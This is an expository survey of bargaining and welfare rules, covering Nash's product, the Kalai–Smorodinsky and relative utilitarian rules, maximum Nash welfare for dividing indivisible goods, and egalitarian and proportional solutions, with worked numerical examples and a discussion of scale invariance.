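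Nash's rule needs one expert, who accepts only equal weights. Relative maximin, which the companion paper calls the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, needs one expert who finds all weights equally plausible, because the lowest product then puts all the weight on the smallest share. Relative utilitarianism needs a separate expert for each list of weights. For the shares (1, 0.3), the highest report comes from the expert whose weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.3. That expert's weighted product is about 0.757 and plausibility factor about 0.858, which multiply to 0.65, the average share.

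Nakamura concludes that evaluating outcomes by products does not depend on Nash's full contraction independence. But Nakamura's expression is flexible enough to cover relative utilitarianism, and even the rule that maximises the largest share, so it places little restriction on a rule. Nakamura calls the class too broad and narrows it for a special case in which an arbitrator chooses production technologies.

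Suppose two people each start with one unit of goods, and each technology multiplies their goods by fixed factors every period. The options are (10, 1), (1, 10) and (6, 6). After one period, (6, 6) has the largest total, 12 against 11. After two periods, the outcomes are (100, 1), (1, 100) and (36, 36), and the unequal options have the larger total, 101 against 72. Relative utilitarianism therefore chooses a different technology depending on when we measure the results, while Nash's rule chooses (6, 6) both times.

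Nakamura requires that the choice not depend on the date. He also requires that if the arbitrator would pick either of two technologies, the choices for two periods must include using one in the first period and the other in the second, or something at least as good. The remaining rules maximise the smallest weighted product of shares over a single set of weights. They correspond to the relative fair rules, with products in place of sums.

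Which of the two families is more convincing thus depends on what people are dividing. The axiom of equal addition independence suits benefits that arrive as fixed amounts, and the axiom of independence of timing suits benefits that compound. Relative maximin satisfies both.

### From the largest sum to equal shares

Sobel's family connects the three main rules for two people. It maximises $\left(\tfrac12 x_1^r + \tfrac12 x_2^r\right)^{1/r}$ in normalised problems, so it belongs to Nakamura's class, and lowering $r$ gives more importance to the smaller share. If the frontier of a normalised problem is a smooth curve $x_2 = f(x_1)$, the chosen point satisfies

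$$\left(\frac{x_2}{x_1}\right)^{1-r} = -f'(x_1).$$

The right-hand side is the amount person 2 loses for each small unit that person 1 gains. When $r$ is 1, the left-hand side is 1, so the rule selects the point where one person gains a percentage point for each one the other loses. When $r$ is 0, one person's percentage gain equals the other's percentage loss, as in Nash's rule. As $r$ falls without limit, any difference between the shares makes the left-hand side very large or very small, so the shares must become equal.

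The table shows the outcomes, in shares, for two problems. One is the tariff negotiation with the risk-averse candidate. In the other, the frontier is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.4), so Ada can have her maximum while Ben still has 40 per cent of his.

| Rule | Candidate, Union | Tariff | Ada, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism ($r = 1$) | 0.500, 0.750 | 25.0% | 1.000, 0.400 |
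| $r = ½$ | 0.557, 0.690 | 31.0% | 1.000, 0.400 |
| Nash ($r \to 0$) | 0.577, 0.667 | 33.3% | 0.833, 0.500 |
| $r = -1$ | 0.594, 0.647 | 35.3% | 0.728, 0.564 |
| $r = -5$ | 0.609, 0.629 | 37.1% | 0.659, 0.605 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, relative maximin ($r \to -\infty$) | 0.618, 0.618 | 38.2% | 0.625, 0.625 |
| Relative fair, weight 0.55 on the smaller share | 0.611, 0.627 | 37.3% | 1.000, 0.400 |

In the tariff problem, moving from relative utilitarianism to equal shares raises the smaller share from 50 to 62 per cent and lowers the total by only about 1 per cent. The same change lowers Ada and Ben's total from 1.4 to 1.25, so the choice of rule matters much more to them.

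The relative fair rule in the last row gives nearly equal shares in the tariff problem but agrees with relative utilitarianism in Ada and Ben's. Along their frontier, Ada gains 1 point for every 0.6 that Ben loses, so the rule would select equal shares only if the weight on his share were more than 0.625, and here it is 0.55. Sobel's rules with negative $r$ respond more gradually, because the weight they put on the smaller share grows with the gap.

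Rachmilevitch reports that Sobel's rules guarantee each person half of their maximum exactly when $r$ is 0 or less. The paper also proves that these are the only rules in the family that always lie between Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Ben's column shows him getting 40 per cent when $r$ is ½ and exactly 50 per cent under Nash's rule, where $r$ is 0. Nash's rule is therefore the rule in the family closest to relative utilitarianism that still guarantees everyone half of their maximum.

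Several economists have recommended Nash's rule as a compromise between the largest sum and equal shares. Nakamura prefers the relative fair rules for this purpose because he finds a product of utilities hard to interpret morally. His objection seems too harsh, since comparing percentage gains with percentage losses gives the product a clear meaning. But a weight of 0.6 on the smaller share is easier to explain than an exponent of −1.

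Differences between the rules may also shrink when people can misrepresent their preferences. Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* studies people who report utility functions, truthfully or not, to a relative utilitarian arbitrator, who divides several goods among them. It compares the result with a market in which everyone has the same income to spend on the goods. With a technical modification, any equilibrium of this market under people's true preferences is also a stable result of the reporting game, meaning that nobody could gain by changing only their own report. Under further conditions, these are the only stable results in which people do not randomise their reports.

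Sobel had already shown in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) that, for two people, the same market outcomes can be stable under a class of rules that includes Nash's and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. An arbitrator who doesn't know people's true utilities may therefore end up with the same division whichever of several rules in the table they choose.

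## The Nash welfare function: ranking social states and dividing goods

An arbitrator only has to find the best outcome. A government may need to rank all of them, since its first choice can turn out to be impossible. The Nash social welfare function ranks outcomes by the product of people's utilities,

$$W(x) = x_1x_2\cdots x_n.$$

Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, calls a consistent ranking of all utility lists a social welfare ordering.

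Social states differ in more than utilities, but three conditions together ensure that only utilities affect the ranking. The method must work whatever people's utility functions are. Its ranking of two states may depend only on the utilities people get in those two. And if everyone is indifferent between two states, society must be too. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* reports a 1977 result of d'Aspremont and Gevers and of Sen that, with at least three states, any method that meets these conditions ranks states by applying one fixed ordering to their utility lists.

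### Why the product

For an ordering, scale invariance means that $x$ ranks at least as high as $y$ exactly when $ax$ ranks at least as high as $ay$. Anonymity means that reshuffling a list does not change its rank. Suppose all utilities are positive.

By anonymity, (1, 2) ties with (2, 1). If we double Ada's utilities, scale invariance makes (2, 2) tie with (4, 1). Similarly, $(1, t)$ ties with $(t, 1)$ for any positive number $t$, so by rescaling, multiplying one person's utility by $t$ and dividing another's by $t$ never changes a list's rank. A chain of such changes leads from any list to any other with the same product, so lists with equal products tie. If $x$ has a larger product than $y$, we can shrink everyone's utility in $x$ by the same factor until the products are equal. The shrunken list ties with $y$ and is worse for everyone than $x$, so by efficiency $x$ ranks above $y$.

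As with choice rules, we need continuity only if we drop anonymity. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) shows that the efficient, scale-invariant and continuous orderings are then those that rank by a weighted product, as the proof by logarithms suggests.

Moulin's derivation shows why it matters that each person's unit can vary separately. He treats utilities as comparable and requires only that a common change of unit leave the ranking unchanged. He also assumes continuity, no preference for inequality, and that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. These conditions allow a whole family of orderings, including the sums of $x_i^p$ for positive $p$ up to 1, the sums of $-x_i^{-q}$ for positive $q$ and, between the two, the sum of logarithms, which ranks lists by their product.

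### Without a zero, Arrow's impossibility returns

Now suppose that each person's zero is as arbitrary as their unit, so the ranking must also stay the same when we add a constant to anyone's utilities. By anonymity, (1, 2) still ties with (2, 1). Doubling Ben's utilities and subtracting 1 turns his 2 into 3 and leaves his 1 unchanged, so (1, 3) ties with (2, 1). If we instead start from the first tie, double Ada's utilities and subtract 1, and add 1 to Ben's, (1, 3) also ties with (3, 2). So (2, 1) ties with (3, 2), even though (3, 2) is better for both people.

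Giving up anonymity does not help much. Changing the units and origins of their utility scales can turn any conflict between Ada and Ben into any other in which they take the same sides. So if Ada's preference prevails in one such conflict, it prevails in all of them, and she is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities do not avoid this when society may consider only two options at a time. They measure the size of one utility difference relative to another, but two options give each person only one difference. A common zero gives each person two, from zero to each option, and their ratio does not depend on the unit. Relative utilitarianism gets a second difference from each person's best and worst options.

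### Kaneko and Nakamura's theorem

In *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979), Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura (not the Nakamura whose share-based rules we have discussed) assumed an "origin", a state that everyone agrees is the worst. They used it as the zero point for utility, measuring each person's utility as the gain over it. Individuals have von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences over lotteries, and society must also rank these lotteries.

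Kaneko and Nakamura's first axiom is that society respects unanimous preferences. The second, a version of Arrow's independence condition, says that society's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank lotteries over those options and the origin, not on the options' names. The others are anonymity and continuity. Kaneko and Nakamura proved that the only method satisfying these axioms ranks lotteries by the product of people's expected gains over the origin.

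Suppose Ada prefers $x$ to $y$, and is indifferent between getting $y$ for certain and a lottery that gives her $x$ with probability 0.5 and the origin otherwise. Ben prefers $y$ to $x$, and is indifferent between $x$ and a lottery that gives him $y$ with probability 0.6 and the origin otherwise. Moving from $x$ to $y$ then halves Ada's utility and multiplies Ben's by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The product of their utilities falls by a sixth, so $x$ ranks higher under the Nash welfare function. This ranking doesn't depend on either person's unit of utility or on what else they might like.

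In *Reformulation of the Nash social welfare function for a continuum of individuals*, Kaneko (1984) later gave a shorter derivation for societies so large that each individual is negligible, and showed that the continuity axiom is unnecessary in this case.

### Where the origin comes from

In bargaining, disagreement provides the zero. A society usually has no comparable outcome, and the ranking can depend heavily on what takes its place.

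In one of Moulin's examples, five people share an office and must choose one of six kinds of background music. Person 1 gets a utility of 10 from music they like and 0 from other music. Persons 2 and 3 each get 6 or 1, person 4 gets 5 or 1, and person 5 gets 3 or 0. Each kind of music pleases either person 1 and one of persons 2, 3 and 4, or person 5 and two of those three. Either person 1 or person 5 therefore always gets 0, so the product of utilities is zero for every option and the Nash function ranks them all equally.

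Changing the origin can change the winner even when nobody's preferences change. If the origin is slightly worse, so that everyone's utilities rise by 1, the music that pleases persons 2, 3 and 5 comes first. If the utilities rise by 10 instead, the winners are the two options that please person 1 and either person 2 or person 3.

Suppose the origin is worse by $K_1$ for Ada and $K_2$ for Ben. The product becomes

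$$(K_1 + x_1)(K_2 + x_2) = K_1K_2\left(1 + \frac{x_1}{K_1} + \frac{x_2}{K_2} + \frac{x_1x_2}{K_1K_2}\right).$$

When $K_1$ and $K_2$ are very large, the last term hardly matters, and the ranking is close to that given by a weighted sum. The worse the origin is for Ada, the less her ordinary gains count. A planner who takes the worst state anyone can imagine as the origin will therefore act much like a utilitarian whose weights depend on how bad that state is for each person. The choice of origin thus brings back a comparison between people, even though scale invariance removes comparisons of their units.

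Some kinds of welfare may have a natural zero. Nebel considers this possibility in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, where welfare is measured as we measure length, by joining objects together and comparing the results. It is a separate question whether welfare can be measured this way, but if it can, its scale has a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit, which is what the Nash function requires.

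### Each person's own worst outcome

Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, ranks policies with uncertain results when people may disagree about both how likely the outcomes are and how good they are. He sets each person's zero of utility at that person's own worst relevant outcome, so people need not agree on what is worst. He then ranks policies by multiplying people's expected utilities, each raised to a weight that may depend on everyone's beliefs but not on their tastes.

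The main axiom, independence of harmless expansions, requires that society's ranking of two policies not change when we add outcomes that everyone finds at least as good as their worst original outcome. The other axioms are continuity and respect for unanimous preferences. Sprumont motivates the main axiom with medical research, where we know what it is like to have no treatment but may not know how good a treatment could become.

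Suppose Ada and Ben have different diseases. For each of them, no treatment is worth 0, a good treatment 0.5 and an excellent one 1. One policy is certain to give Ada a good treatment and has an even chance of giving Ben one, so it is worth (0.5, 0.25). The other reverses their positions and is worth (0.25, 0.5). Relative utilitarianism ranks the policies equally. If we then learn that an excellent treatment for Ben's disease is impossible, a good treatment becomes his best outcome and is now worth 1, so his numbers double. The totals become 1 and 1.25, and the second policy wins, although neither policy could have produced the excellent treatment. The product ranks the policies equally both before and after.

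Sprumont derives scale invariance instead of assuming it. New outcomes may be better than anyone's old favourite, so nobody's best outcome can serve as the unit of utility. Each person's utility function then has a fixed zero but no fixed unit. A ranking based on preferences alone cannot depend on which unit we pick, so it must be scale invariant, and this leads to the product of utilities. This is a more practical reason for the axiom than the one about the meaning of utility, because it applies whenever we cannot tell how well off people could become.

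The method remains sensitive to which outcome sits at the bottom of each person's scale. Suppose Ada and Ben each want an indivisible item, and we can allocate it by lottery. The product is largest when the odds are even. Now add an outcome that Ben loves and Ada finds dreadful. On the new scales, winning the item is worth 1 to Ada and losing it 0.9, while for Ben winning is worth 0.1 and losing 0. Among lotteries for the item, the product is now largest when Ben gets it for certain, because losing it is a minor disappointment for Ada compared with the dreadful outcome.

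Sprumont notes that no method can avoid every such reversal. If the independence axiom is extended to harmful additions, no method satisfies all three axioms, which is a version of Arrow's theorem. We could instead fix each person's zero at their best outcome, which suits the sharing of burdens, where the worst case may be hard to identify. The corresponding rule minimizes the product of people's losses. But that product is zero whenever someone loses nothing, so the rule ranks leaving one person with the whole burden above drawing lots for who bears it.

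### Choosing the reference point together with the outcome

Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, considers two roommates in the only available flat in town. They can agree on rules about cleaning and music, but if they don't, they will still live together and settle into some pattern of behaviour. Nobody can predict that pattern, so the problem has no disagreement point. He cites proofs by Conley and colleagues, Sen, and Myerson that without such a point, no rule satisfies the usual bargaining axioms.

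Vartiainen's solution is to select two points from the feasible set, an outcome $s$ and a reference point $r$ that is no better for either person. For two people and convex sets, he extends Nash's four axioms to such pairs and proves that only one method satisfies them. It maximises

$$(s_1 - r_1)(s_2 - r_2)$$

over both points at once. The outcome is then the one Nash's rule would choose if $r$ were the disagreement point. The proof applies Nash's geometric argument at both ends, enclosing the feasible set in a symmetric rectangle that touches it at $s$ and at $r$.

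Vartiainen's method can be applied to the couple choosing between the park (4, 1), the cinema (1, 3) and home (0, 0) without assuming that they stay at home if they disagree. It selects home as the reference point because home is worst for both, and the outcome is a lottery with a 58 per cent chance of the park. If the walk in the hailstorm (−8, 0) is also possible, it replaces home as the reference point and the couple go to the cinema for certain. This makes sense if they might end up in the hailstorm. Otherwise, an option that neither would choose has again determined the outcome, and anyone who wants to influence the result has a reason to argue about which bad options belong in the feasible set.

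### Utilities below zero

Even with a fixed origin, some people's utilities may fall below it, as when a policy leaves them worse off than the status quo. Multiplying the utilities then no longer works, since (−2, −2) has a larger product than (−1, −1) even though it is worse for both people.

No other formula can fix this and satisfy all three axioms. Anonymity makes (1, −1) tie with (−1, 1), and doubling Ada's utilities then makes (2, −1) tie with (−2, 1). Anonymity also makes (2, −1) tie with (−1, 2). So (−2, 1) ties with (−1, 2), even though (−1, 2) is better for both people. Weymark and Tsui prove that if we drop anonymity and keep continuity, one person must dictate the ranking.

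When utilities can be zero, an ordering that ranks positive utilities by their product cannot be both continuous and strongly efficient. Strong efficiency ranks (0, 2) above (0, 1), though both have product 0. But for every positive $\varepsilon$, $(3\varepsilon, 1)$ has a larger product than $(\varepsilon, 2)$, so as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, continuity implies that (0, 1) ranks at least as high as (0, 2). Weymark and Tsui show that no choice of weights avoids this kind of conflict. Discontinuous orderings can use one formula where everyone gains and others where some people lose, because rescaling never changes a sign.

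### Dividing indivisible goods

Dividing an inheritance avoids many of these difficulties, because receiving nothing is a natural zero. The maximum Nash welfare rule allocates goods to maximise the product of people's utilities. A person's utility is usually the sum of their values for the goods they receive. If no allocation gives everyone something they value, the rule first gives as many people as possible something they value, then maximises the product of those people's utilities.

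*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule's use on Spliddit, a website where each user spreads 1,000 points over the goods. One user had complained that the site's previous algorithm divided five equally valued goods among three people by giving three to one person and one to each of the others. The new rule avoids this division because the product of their utilities is larger when two people get two goods each and the third gets one.

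Suppose Ada and Ben inherit three things, which they value as follows:

| | Painting | Piano | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The product is largest when Ada gets the painting and Ben the rest, which gives them utilities of 6 and 7 and a product of 42. The next best division gives Ada the bicycle too, for a product of 28. The first division also has the largest sum, 13. If Ada doubles all her numbers, the two products become 84 and 56, so the allocation stays the same. But the sum is now largest when Ada gets the piano as well as the painting, since she now values the piano at 6 and Ben values it at 4. If she quadruples her original numbers, maximising the sum gives her all three things.

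*On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which one person values each of ten goods at 1 and the other values each at a billion. Maximising the sum of utilities gives everything to the second person, and maximising the smaller utility gives nine goods to the first. Maximising the product gives them five each.

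### Envy up to one good

An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. This is impossible when there is only one indivisible good and two people want it. Researchers use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, under which, if Ben envies Ada, removing some single good from her bundle would end his envy. Taking turns to pick goods meets this standard but may leave two people with a swap that would benefit both. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that when each person's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its goods, every allocation with the largest product of people's values is envy-free up to one good and strongly efficient.

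To see why, suppose Ben still envies Ada's bundle whichever single good we remove from it. Of the goods in it that Ben values, we give him the one with the smallest ratio of Ada's value to his. This good makes up no larger a fraction of the old bundle's value for Ada than for Ben. Ben still values his new bundle less than Ada's old one, so for him the good makes up a larger fraction of his new bundle than of her old one. Ada's utility therefore falls by a smaller fraction than Ben's would if he gave the good back. The transfer raises the product of utilities, so the original allocation did not maximize it.

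The proof compares only fractions, and the standard does not depend on units, because Ben judges both bundles by his own values. This gives the product an advantage over other formulas. In *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, Suksompong (2022) considers rules that maximise a sum $f(x_1) + \dots + f(x_n)$ for some increasing function $f$. He proves that if such a rule always achieves envy-freeness up to one good when everyone can get something they value, $f$ must be a logarithm, up to a constant and a positive factor, so the rule maximises the product.

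His proof uses only two people. Suppose Ada values each of $2k$ goods at $y$ and Ben values each at $z$. One more good is worthless to Ada and worth slightly less than $z$ to Ben. The rule must give Ben the extra good, and the standard then requires an equal split of the others. The rule chooses this split only if raising Ada from $k$ goods to $k+1$ adds no more to the sum than the same step adds for Ben, apart from the slight difference in the extra good's value. We can choose $y$ and $z$ freely and swap them, so $f((k+1)x) - f(kx)$ must be the same for every $x$. For example, going from two goods to three must add the same amount whether each good is worth one point or a thousand. Only a logarithm has this property for every $k$.

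*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) drops the assumption that the rule maximises a sum and covers all welfarist rules, which maximise some function of people's utilities. If that function is continuous and strictly increasing when all utilities are positive, it must rank allocations by the product of those utilities to meet the standard.

Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, prove that no other rules qualify even if the standard is weakened to allow the removal of any fixed number $k$ of goods instead of one. The result also holds for a proportional standard, under which each person's bundle, together with some $k$ further goods, must be worth at least $1/n$ of their value for all the goods. Since that value is the person's achievable utility here, this standard is midpoint domination with an allowance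 of $k$ goods.

Their proof uses only identical goods. If $n$ people divide $nL$ of them, either standard requires everyone to get roughly $L$, and the allowance becomes negligible as $L$ grows. Let $x$ be the utilities from the equal division and $y$ the utilities from any other division. The ratios $y_i/x_i$ then sum to $n$, which is the equation of the sloping side of the triangle in Nash's proof. The welfare function must never rank such a $y$ above $x$, and only functions of the product of utilities meet this condition for every $x$.

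These theorems do not cover rules that normalise people's values first. Eckart and colleagues divide each person's utility by their value for all the goods, then maximise a generalised average with exponent $p$, like those in Sobel's family. With two people, this rule achieves envy-freeness up to one good whenever $p$ is 0 or less. With three or more, it can violate even proportionality up to one good when $p$ is negative. Eckart and colleagues also prove that no welfarist rule guarantees even approximate versions of these standards for chores, which are tasks people want to avoid.

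The product's advantage also shrinks when people's values are restricted. *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2024) attributes its unique fairness to scale invariance. If goods are identical and everyone's values have the same total, maximizing the sum of any strictly concave function of utilities achieves envy-freeness up to one good. When all values are whole numbers, as on Spliddit, the harmonic rule also always achieves it. This rule scores a utility of $x$ as $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1x$ and maximizes the total score.

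The harmonic rule can avoid a serious drawback of the product. In an example with ten people and ten goods, the first person values only the first good, at 10. Each of the others values their own good at 1 and the previous person's at 9. Maximizing the product selects the only allocation that gives everyone something they value. The first person gets 10 and everyone else gets 1, for a total of 19. The harmonic rule leaves the second person with nothing, gives the first and the last 10 each, and gives the other seven 9 each, for a total of 83. Both allocations are envy-free up to one good. Maximizing the product raises one person from 0 to 1 at a loss of 8 or 9 to each of eight others, and it would do so however large their losses were.

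## The egalitarian rule and the case against rescaling

The Nash product and the share-based rules work without a common unit of utility. The egalitarian rule needs one, because it gives everyone the same gain over disagreement and makes that gain as large as possible. It belongs to a class that Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, introduced. A proportional rule has a fixed list of positive numbers $p = (p_1, \dots, p_n)$ and always gives people gains in that ratio:

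$$F(X) = t\,p, \qquad t = \max\{r : r\,p \in X\}.$$

The egalitarian rule is the case in which all the $p_i$ are equal. Saglam traces it to John Rawls, who published his theory of justice in 1971.

The ratio in a proportional rule comes from outside the problem, not from what each person could achieve, so Saglam calls these rules "exogenously proportional". In the workshop problem, where Ada could earn 100 dollars and Ben 50, the proportional rule with the ratio 2 to 1 gives them 50 and 25, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does. If Ada's pay falls to Ben's level, so that each could earn 50, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 25 each, but the proportional rule still gives Ada twice as much as Ben, about 33 dollars to his 17.

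### More options hurt nobody

Kalai's main argument for these rules is that they satisfy a strong form of monotonicity, under which nobody loses if the feasible set grows in any way. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates this property. When Ben's favourite outcome in the joint project improved from 100 to 150, that rule cut Ada's utility from 75 to 60. The egalitarian rule leaves both Ada and Ben at 75.

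If people can discard utility, the egalitarian rule is the only single-valued rule that is weakly efficient, symmetric and monotonic in this sense. To see why, let $e$ be the largest equal gain in a feasible set $X$. The set of points that give nobody more than $e$ lies inside $X$ and is symmetric, so any such rule must pick $(e, \dots, e)$ from it. By monotonicity, everyone gets at least $e$ in $X$.

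Nobody can get more than $e$ either. We add to $X$ the point where everyone gets $e + \varepsilon$ and all the lotteries this makes possible. By the same argument, the rule gives everyone at least $e + \varepsilon$ in the larger set. But no point there gives someone more than $e + \varepsilon$ and everyone else at least that much, because $X$ would then contain a larger equal gain than $e$. So everyone gets exactly $e + \varepsilon$ in the larger set and, by monotonicity, no more than that in $X$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, everyone gets exactly $e$ in $X$.

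The egalitarian rule is not scale-invariant, so a standard rule cannot satisfy this monotonicity axiom. Dropping symmetry helps only in the extreme case of rules that always give one fixed person everything and the others nothing. These rules are both monotonic and scale-invariant, but a proportional rule under which everyone gains is never scale-invariant.

*Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* (Carvalho, 2021) presents Roth's improved version of Kalai's theorem, which covers the whole class of proportional solutions. Its axioms are homogeneity, a gain for everyone, contraction independence, continuity and a weaker form of monotonicity. This weaker monotonicity rules out a loss for a person only when the feasible set grows without giving the others any new combinations of utilities among themselves. Carvalho shows that continuity is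 needed only for feasible sets in which someone can lose utility at the frontier without anyone else being able to gain.

Proportional rules also suit negotiations in stages. Under Kalai's axiom of step-by-step negotiation, people can settle a smaller problem first, treat its outcome as the new disagreement point, and reach the same final agreement as if they had settled the larger problem at once. The egalitarian rule satisfies this axiom because equal gains in each stage add up to equal gains overall. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates it because a first settlement changes how much more each person could gain.

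Rachmilevitch (2012) uses a related idea in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*. Suppose Ada and Ben do not yet know whether some extra options will become available, and worry that talks may collapse before they find out. Under a proportional rule, they can sign a fallback agreement now that is better for both than disagreement and will not affect the final outcome, whether or not the options appear. Rachmilevitch proves that, among rules that are continuous and invariant to shifts of origin and that never leave anyone worse off than disagreement, only proportional rules always allow this.

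Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, also starts from a condition on sequences of problems. If a two-person rule satisfies this condition, is weakly efficient, gives both people a gain and meets a condition called uniformity, then it must equalise gains on some pair of utility scales, though not necessarily the scales first used to describe the problem.

Monotonicity makes the egalitarian rule wasteful. If Ada can get up to 1 and Ben up to 2, regardless of what the other gets, the rule gives them 1 each, although Ben could get 2 without Ada getting any less.

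### The tariff when one side's numbers are ten times as large

In the tariff negotiation, the risk-averse candidate's utility is $\sqrt t$ and the Union's is $1 - t$. Each side can achieve at most 1, so the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules pick the same outcome. If we multiply the candidate's utility by 10, the egalitarian rule gives each side the utility $x$ that solves $x = 1 - (x/10)^2$, which is about 0.99. The table compares the two versions. The equal-loss rule, which Youngsub Chun proposed in 1988, makes everyone fall short of their maximum achievable utility by the same amount.

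| Rule | Original outcome | Tariff | Outcome after multiplying by 10 | Tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (0.618, 0.618) | 38.2% | (0.990, 0.990) | 1.0% |
| Utilitarian | (0.500, 0.750) | 25.0% | (10, 0) | 100% |
| Equal-loss | (0.618, 0.618) | 38.2% | (9.16, 0.161) | 83.9% |
| Nash | (0.577, 0.667) | 33.3% | (5.77, 0.667) | 33.3% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.618, 0.618) | 38.2% | (6.18, 0.618) | 38.2% |
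| Relative utilitarianism | (0.500, 0.750) | 25.0% | (5.00, 0.750) | 25.0% |

Under the last three rules, both sides keep their shares and the tariff stays the same. The first three change the tariff a lot, but in different directions. The egalitarian rule almost abolishes it, because a tiny tariff now gives the candidate as much as the Union gets from nearly free trade. The utilitarian rule instead gives the candidate everything.

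If the factor of 10 reflects only a choice of unit, these swings are absurd. But if the candidate really does gain ten times as much from every tariff, on a scale that both sides accept, the constant tariff needs explaining instead.

### When gains are comparable

Suppose a nurse has ten doses of a painkiller for two patients. Each dose relieves ten units of pain for the first patient and one unit for the second, and the nurse can compare their pain. Every standard scale-invariant rule gives them five doses each, as it would if the drug worked equally well for both. To satisfy scale invariance, the nurse must ignore the difference in how much the drug helps each patient, which is the most relevant fact about the case.

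The egalitarian rule uses this fact, but perhaps not in the way the nurse would want. It gives the first patient less than one dose and the second more than nine, so that both get about nine units of relief. The utilitarian rule gives the first patient all ten doses. If the first patient was in far worse pain to begin with, equal relief also leaves that patient far worse off. Someone who rejects scale invariance because it ignores the patients' pain therefore still has to decide how to use that information.

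*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* makes a similar distinction. If the arbitrator already has a welfare function from outside the bargaining problem, the usual objection that contraction independence ignores bargaining power loses its force, and scale invariance becomes the questionable axiom.

A defender of the axiom can answer that such comparisons are impossible, which was the original reason for adopting it. The Institute for New Economic Thinking replies that Nash's rule compares people anyway. How the rule balances percentage gains and losses depends on each person's risk aversion, but not on what people need.

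This is a fair criticism of claims that Nash's rule makes no comparisons at all. It does not show that the rule is inconsistent, because the percentages follow from each person's choices between lotteries and do not depend on units. The moral question of why attitudes to risk should affect a fair division when needs do not remains open.

Some of the institute's other examples count equally against the egalitarian rule. In one, from Amartya Sen, unemployed workers accept terrible wages because the alternative is starvation. In another, one of two people on holiday finds 100 dollars, but only the other has the passport needed to exchange it. Both may think the finder deserves more than half. The problem in these cases is the disagreement point or how the pair got the money, and making utilities comparable would not solve it.

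### A new unit or a new problem

A rule defined on feasible sets takes only numbers as input, so it must treat a rise in the candidate's numbers the same way whether someone chose a smaller unit or the candidate now has more at stake. Scale invariance requires the tariff to stay the same in both cases, but the argument that units are arbitrary supports this only when the unit has changed.

In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Morreau and Weymark (2016) examine this problem for social rankings. They credit it to Sen, who observed in 1977 that when everyone's numbers double, an invariance axiom cannot distinguish a general increase in welfare from a halving of the unit. In their example, a society ranks two states by total utility if everyone has at least 25 in both, and otherwise by the utility of the worst-off person.

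Suppose state $x$ gives two people 40 and 70, and state $y$ gives each of them 50. Everyone is above the threshold, so $x$ wins by 110 to 100. Now suppose everyone's welfare actually halves, giving (20, 35) in $x$ and (25, 25) in $y$. Then $y$ wins because the first person would be below the threshold in $x$. If we next switch to a unit half as large, the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50). The switch doesn't change anyone's welfare, so $y$ should still win. But a method that uses only the numbers must rank $x$ first again.

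Morreau and Weymark solve this by making the ranking depend on both the numbers and their scales. In the smaller unit, the threshold becomes 50 and $y$ wins. For example, if utility were life expectancy, a threshold of 25 years would become 50 half-years. The invariance axiom then applies only when the numbers and the scale change together, so it constrains only how a ranking translates from one scale to another.

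This defeats the argument from scale invariance to the Nash product. In that argument, (1, 2) tied with (2, 1) by anonymity, and doubling Ada's numbers made (2, 2) tie with (4, 1). On Morreau and Weymark's account, the second tie holds only in the new unit, where Ada's 2 means what 1 used to mean. It does not imply that (2, 2) and (4, 1) tie in the old unit. Any efficient and anonymous ranking could therefore be right on the first scale, and the axiom would only restate it on the second. Nebel goes further and replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they stand for, which distinguishes real changes in well-being from changes of unit from the start.

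The same treatment works for bargaining. Suppose an arbitrator wants the candidate and the Union to gain equally, and one unit of utility is worth the same to both. If we then measure the candidate's utility in units a tenth as large, equal gains correspond to a ratio of 10 to 1. The arbitrator should therefore replace the egalitarian rule with the proportional rule for that ratio, which picks (6.18, 0.618) and leaves the tariff at 38.2 per cent. In general, if we multiply people's utilities by the factors in $a$ and replace $p$ with $(a_1p_1, \dots, a_np_n)$, the agreement does not change. If instead the candidate's gains really are ten times as large, the ratio stays at 1 to 1 and the tariff falls to 1 per cent.

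An egalitarian can therefore accept that units are arbitrary and still reject scale invariance. But this answer assumes that the parties' gains can be compared. Someone who thinks no fact could establish how the candidate's gains compare with the Union's has no way to choose the first ratio, and Nash's reason for the axiom still applies for that person.

Morreau and Weymark note that John Roemer made a similar point about bargaining in 1996, as did Thierry Marchant about bankruptcy in 2008. In a bankruptcy problem, creditors claim more than an estate is worth, and a rule divides the estate among them. The usual scale axiom concerns multiplying the estate and all the claims by the same factor, so it corresponds to homogeneity.

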